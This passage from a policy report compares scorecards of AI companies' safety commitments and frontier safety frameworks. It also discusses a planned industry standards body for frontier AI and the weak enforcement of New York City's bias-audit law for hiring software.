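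Several groups have tried to score more than whether companies publish. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues graded 16 companies on those commitments, using only what the companies had disclosed. In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues examined the 12 frameworks using criteria from risk management in older dangerous industries. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, by Wan, Klyman and colleagues, checks what companies reveal about how they build their models and what happens after release. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for stricter control of AI, reports grades from a panel of reviewers in its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026*.

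| Scorecard | What it scored | Result | Change over time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, 2025 | 16 companies on eight White House commitments | Average just over half of the available points; highest 83 per cent (OpenAI) | Single study |
| Stelling and colleagues, 2025 | 12 frameworks on 65 criteria | From 8 to 35 per cent | Single study |
| Wan and colleagues, 2025 | 13 companies on 100 indicators | Average about 40; from 14 (xAI and Midjourney) to 95 (IBM) | Average 37 in 2023 and 58 in 2024 |
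| Future of Life Institute, 2026 | Developers' safety practices | xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed | Meta rose from sixth to fourth; xAI fell from fourth to seventh |

A company can score low because it acted badly or because it didn't disclose what it did. In the White House study, the companies averaged 17 per cent for protecting their model weights from theft, and 11 of the 16 scored zero. Some of them may protect their weights well but prefer not to describe how. The difference hardly matters to a foreign government, which cannot rely on protection it knows nothing about.

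The study of frameworks is more worrying, because it scored what companies had chosen to publish. Almost none of the frameworks set a numerical limit on the risk the company would accept or named a level of capability at which it would pause development. Such a framework gives the company little reason to change a decision, since no test result would clearly violate it. The companies could do better by adopting one another's practices. Stelling and colleagues calculated that a framework combining the best existing practice from all 12 would score 52 per cent.

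The transparency index fell from 58 to 40 partly because the researchers had made the indicators more demanding and added companies. The pattern within the scores is more useful than the overall drop. Companies revealed little about their training data and computing power, or about how people use their models and with what effects. An affected state would need the information on use and effects for monitoring.

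The safety index allows a rough check on whether companies that signed the EU's code have better safety practices. Mistral signed the whole code and came last. xAI signed the safety chapter and failed, while Meta refused to sign and came fourth. OpenAI, another signatory, ranked first on risk assessment, partly because it used a broader set of tests and more varied outside testing. These cases show that a signature is a poor guide for a government deciding whose assessment to trust. They are too few to establish the code's effect, particularly as the index came out before enforcement began.

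### The developers' own standards body

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a Standards Authority for Frontier AI, which could set such a minimum for the whole industry. It would be modelled on FINRA, the organisation through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves (Stan, 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*). In September 2026 the companies hoped to launch it by the end of the year or early in 2027.

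The plan has become weaker since the summer. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, had proposed a body that the industry would pay for and the federal government would oversee. Its reviews of models before release would be voluntary at first but could later become a condition of selling them, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). By September, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were going ahead without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. FINRA has power over brokers because federal law makes most of them join and a federal agency supervises it, neither of which would be true of the AI body.

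The AI safety organization planned by Google, OpenAI and Anthropic could improve the quality of assessments. 李, in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, lists its planned tasks as supporting outside testing before release and setting rules for reporting incidents, qualifications for auditors, and standards for how developers carry out their earlier promises. Shared rules would make it harder for one company to rely on a vague framework and would help foreign governments compare reports. The planners had not settled whether the organization would test models itself or how membership would work. They did not expect to include Meta or many open-weight developers in the first round.

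Leaving those companies out weakens the plan for the releases that are hardest to reverse, but including them could raise the objection that the three leaders were writing rules for their competitors. The chairman of the US Federal Trade Commission, Andrew Ferguson, has already said he is "deeply suspicious" of AI companies that seek exemptions from competition law while lobbying for regulation. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked for a narrow exemption so that developers could agree on safety standards.

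### New York City's hiring audits

Among procedural rules for AI, compliance has been measured best for a New York City law on tools that score or rank job applicants, which are much simpler than frontier AI. The city has enforced the law since July 2023. An employer that uses such a tool must have an independent auditor check it for bias every year, post a summary of the results, and tell applicants about the tool. The audit compares how often the tool favours people of different sexes and ethnic groups. The law sets no pass mark, so an employer with a bad result may keep using the tool, though ordinary discrimination law still applies.

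In the 2024 study *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues checked how many employers complied by having 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers as a job applicant would. The students found 18 audits and 13 notices to applicants, so fewer than 5 per cent of the employers had posted an audit.

Some of the 95 per cent may not have broken the law, because it applies only if an employer's software substantially assists or replaces human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs does. An employer that lets a manager look at the scores before choosing can conclude that it needs no audit. No public register lists who uses such tools, so outsiders cannot tell exempt employers from those ignoring the law. Chile faced the same problem in its dispute with Bolivia.

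The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reviewed the city's enforcement in December 2025. The responsible department mostly waited for complaints, and received two in two years. It had checked 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's auditors examined the same 32 and found at least 17 possible cases. They also called the city's information line with test questions about hiring software, and three-quarters of the calls did not reach the right department.

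Rules on frontier AI should be easier to enforce because there are few developers, and a compute threshold leaves them less room to argue that a rule does not apply. But relying on complaints would work no better. Rejected applicants seldom know that software made the decision, and Australia learned of the Medicare breach only from OpenAI.
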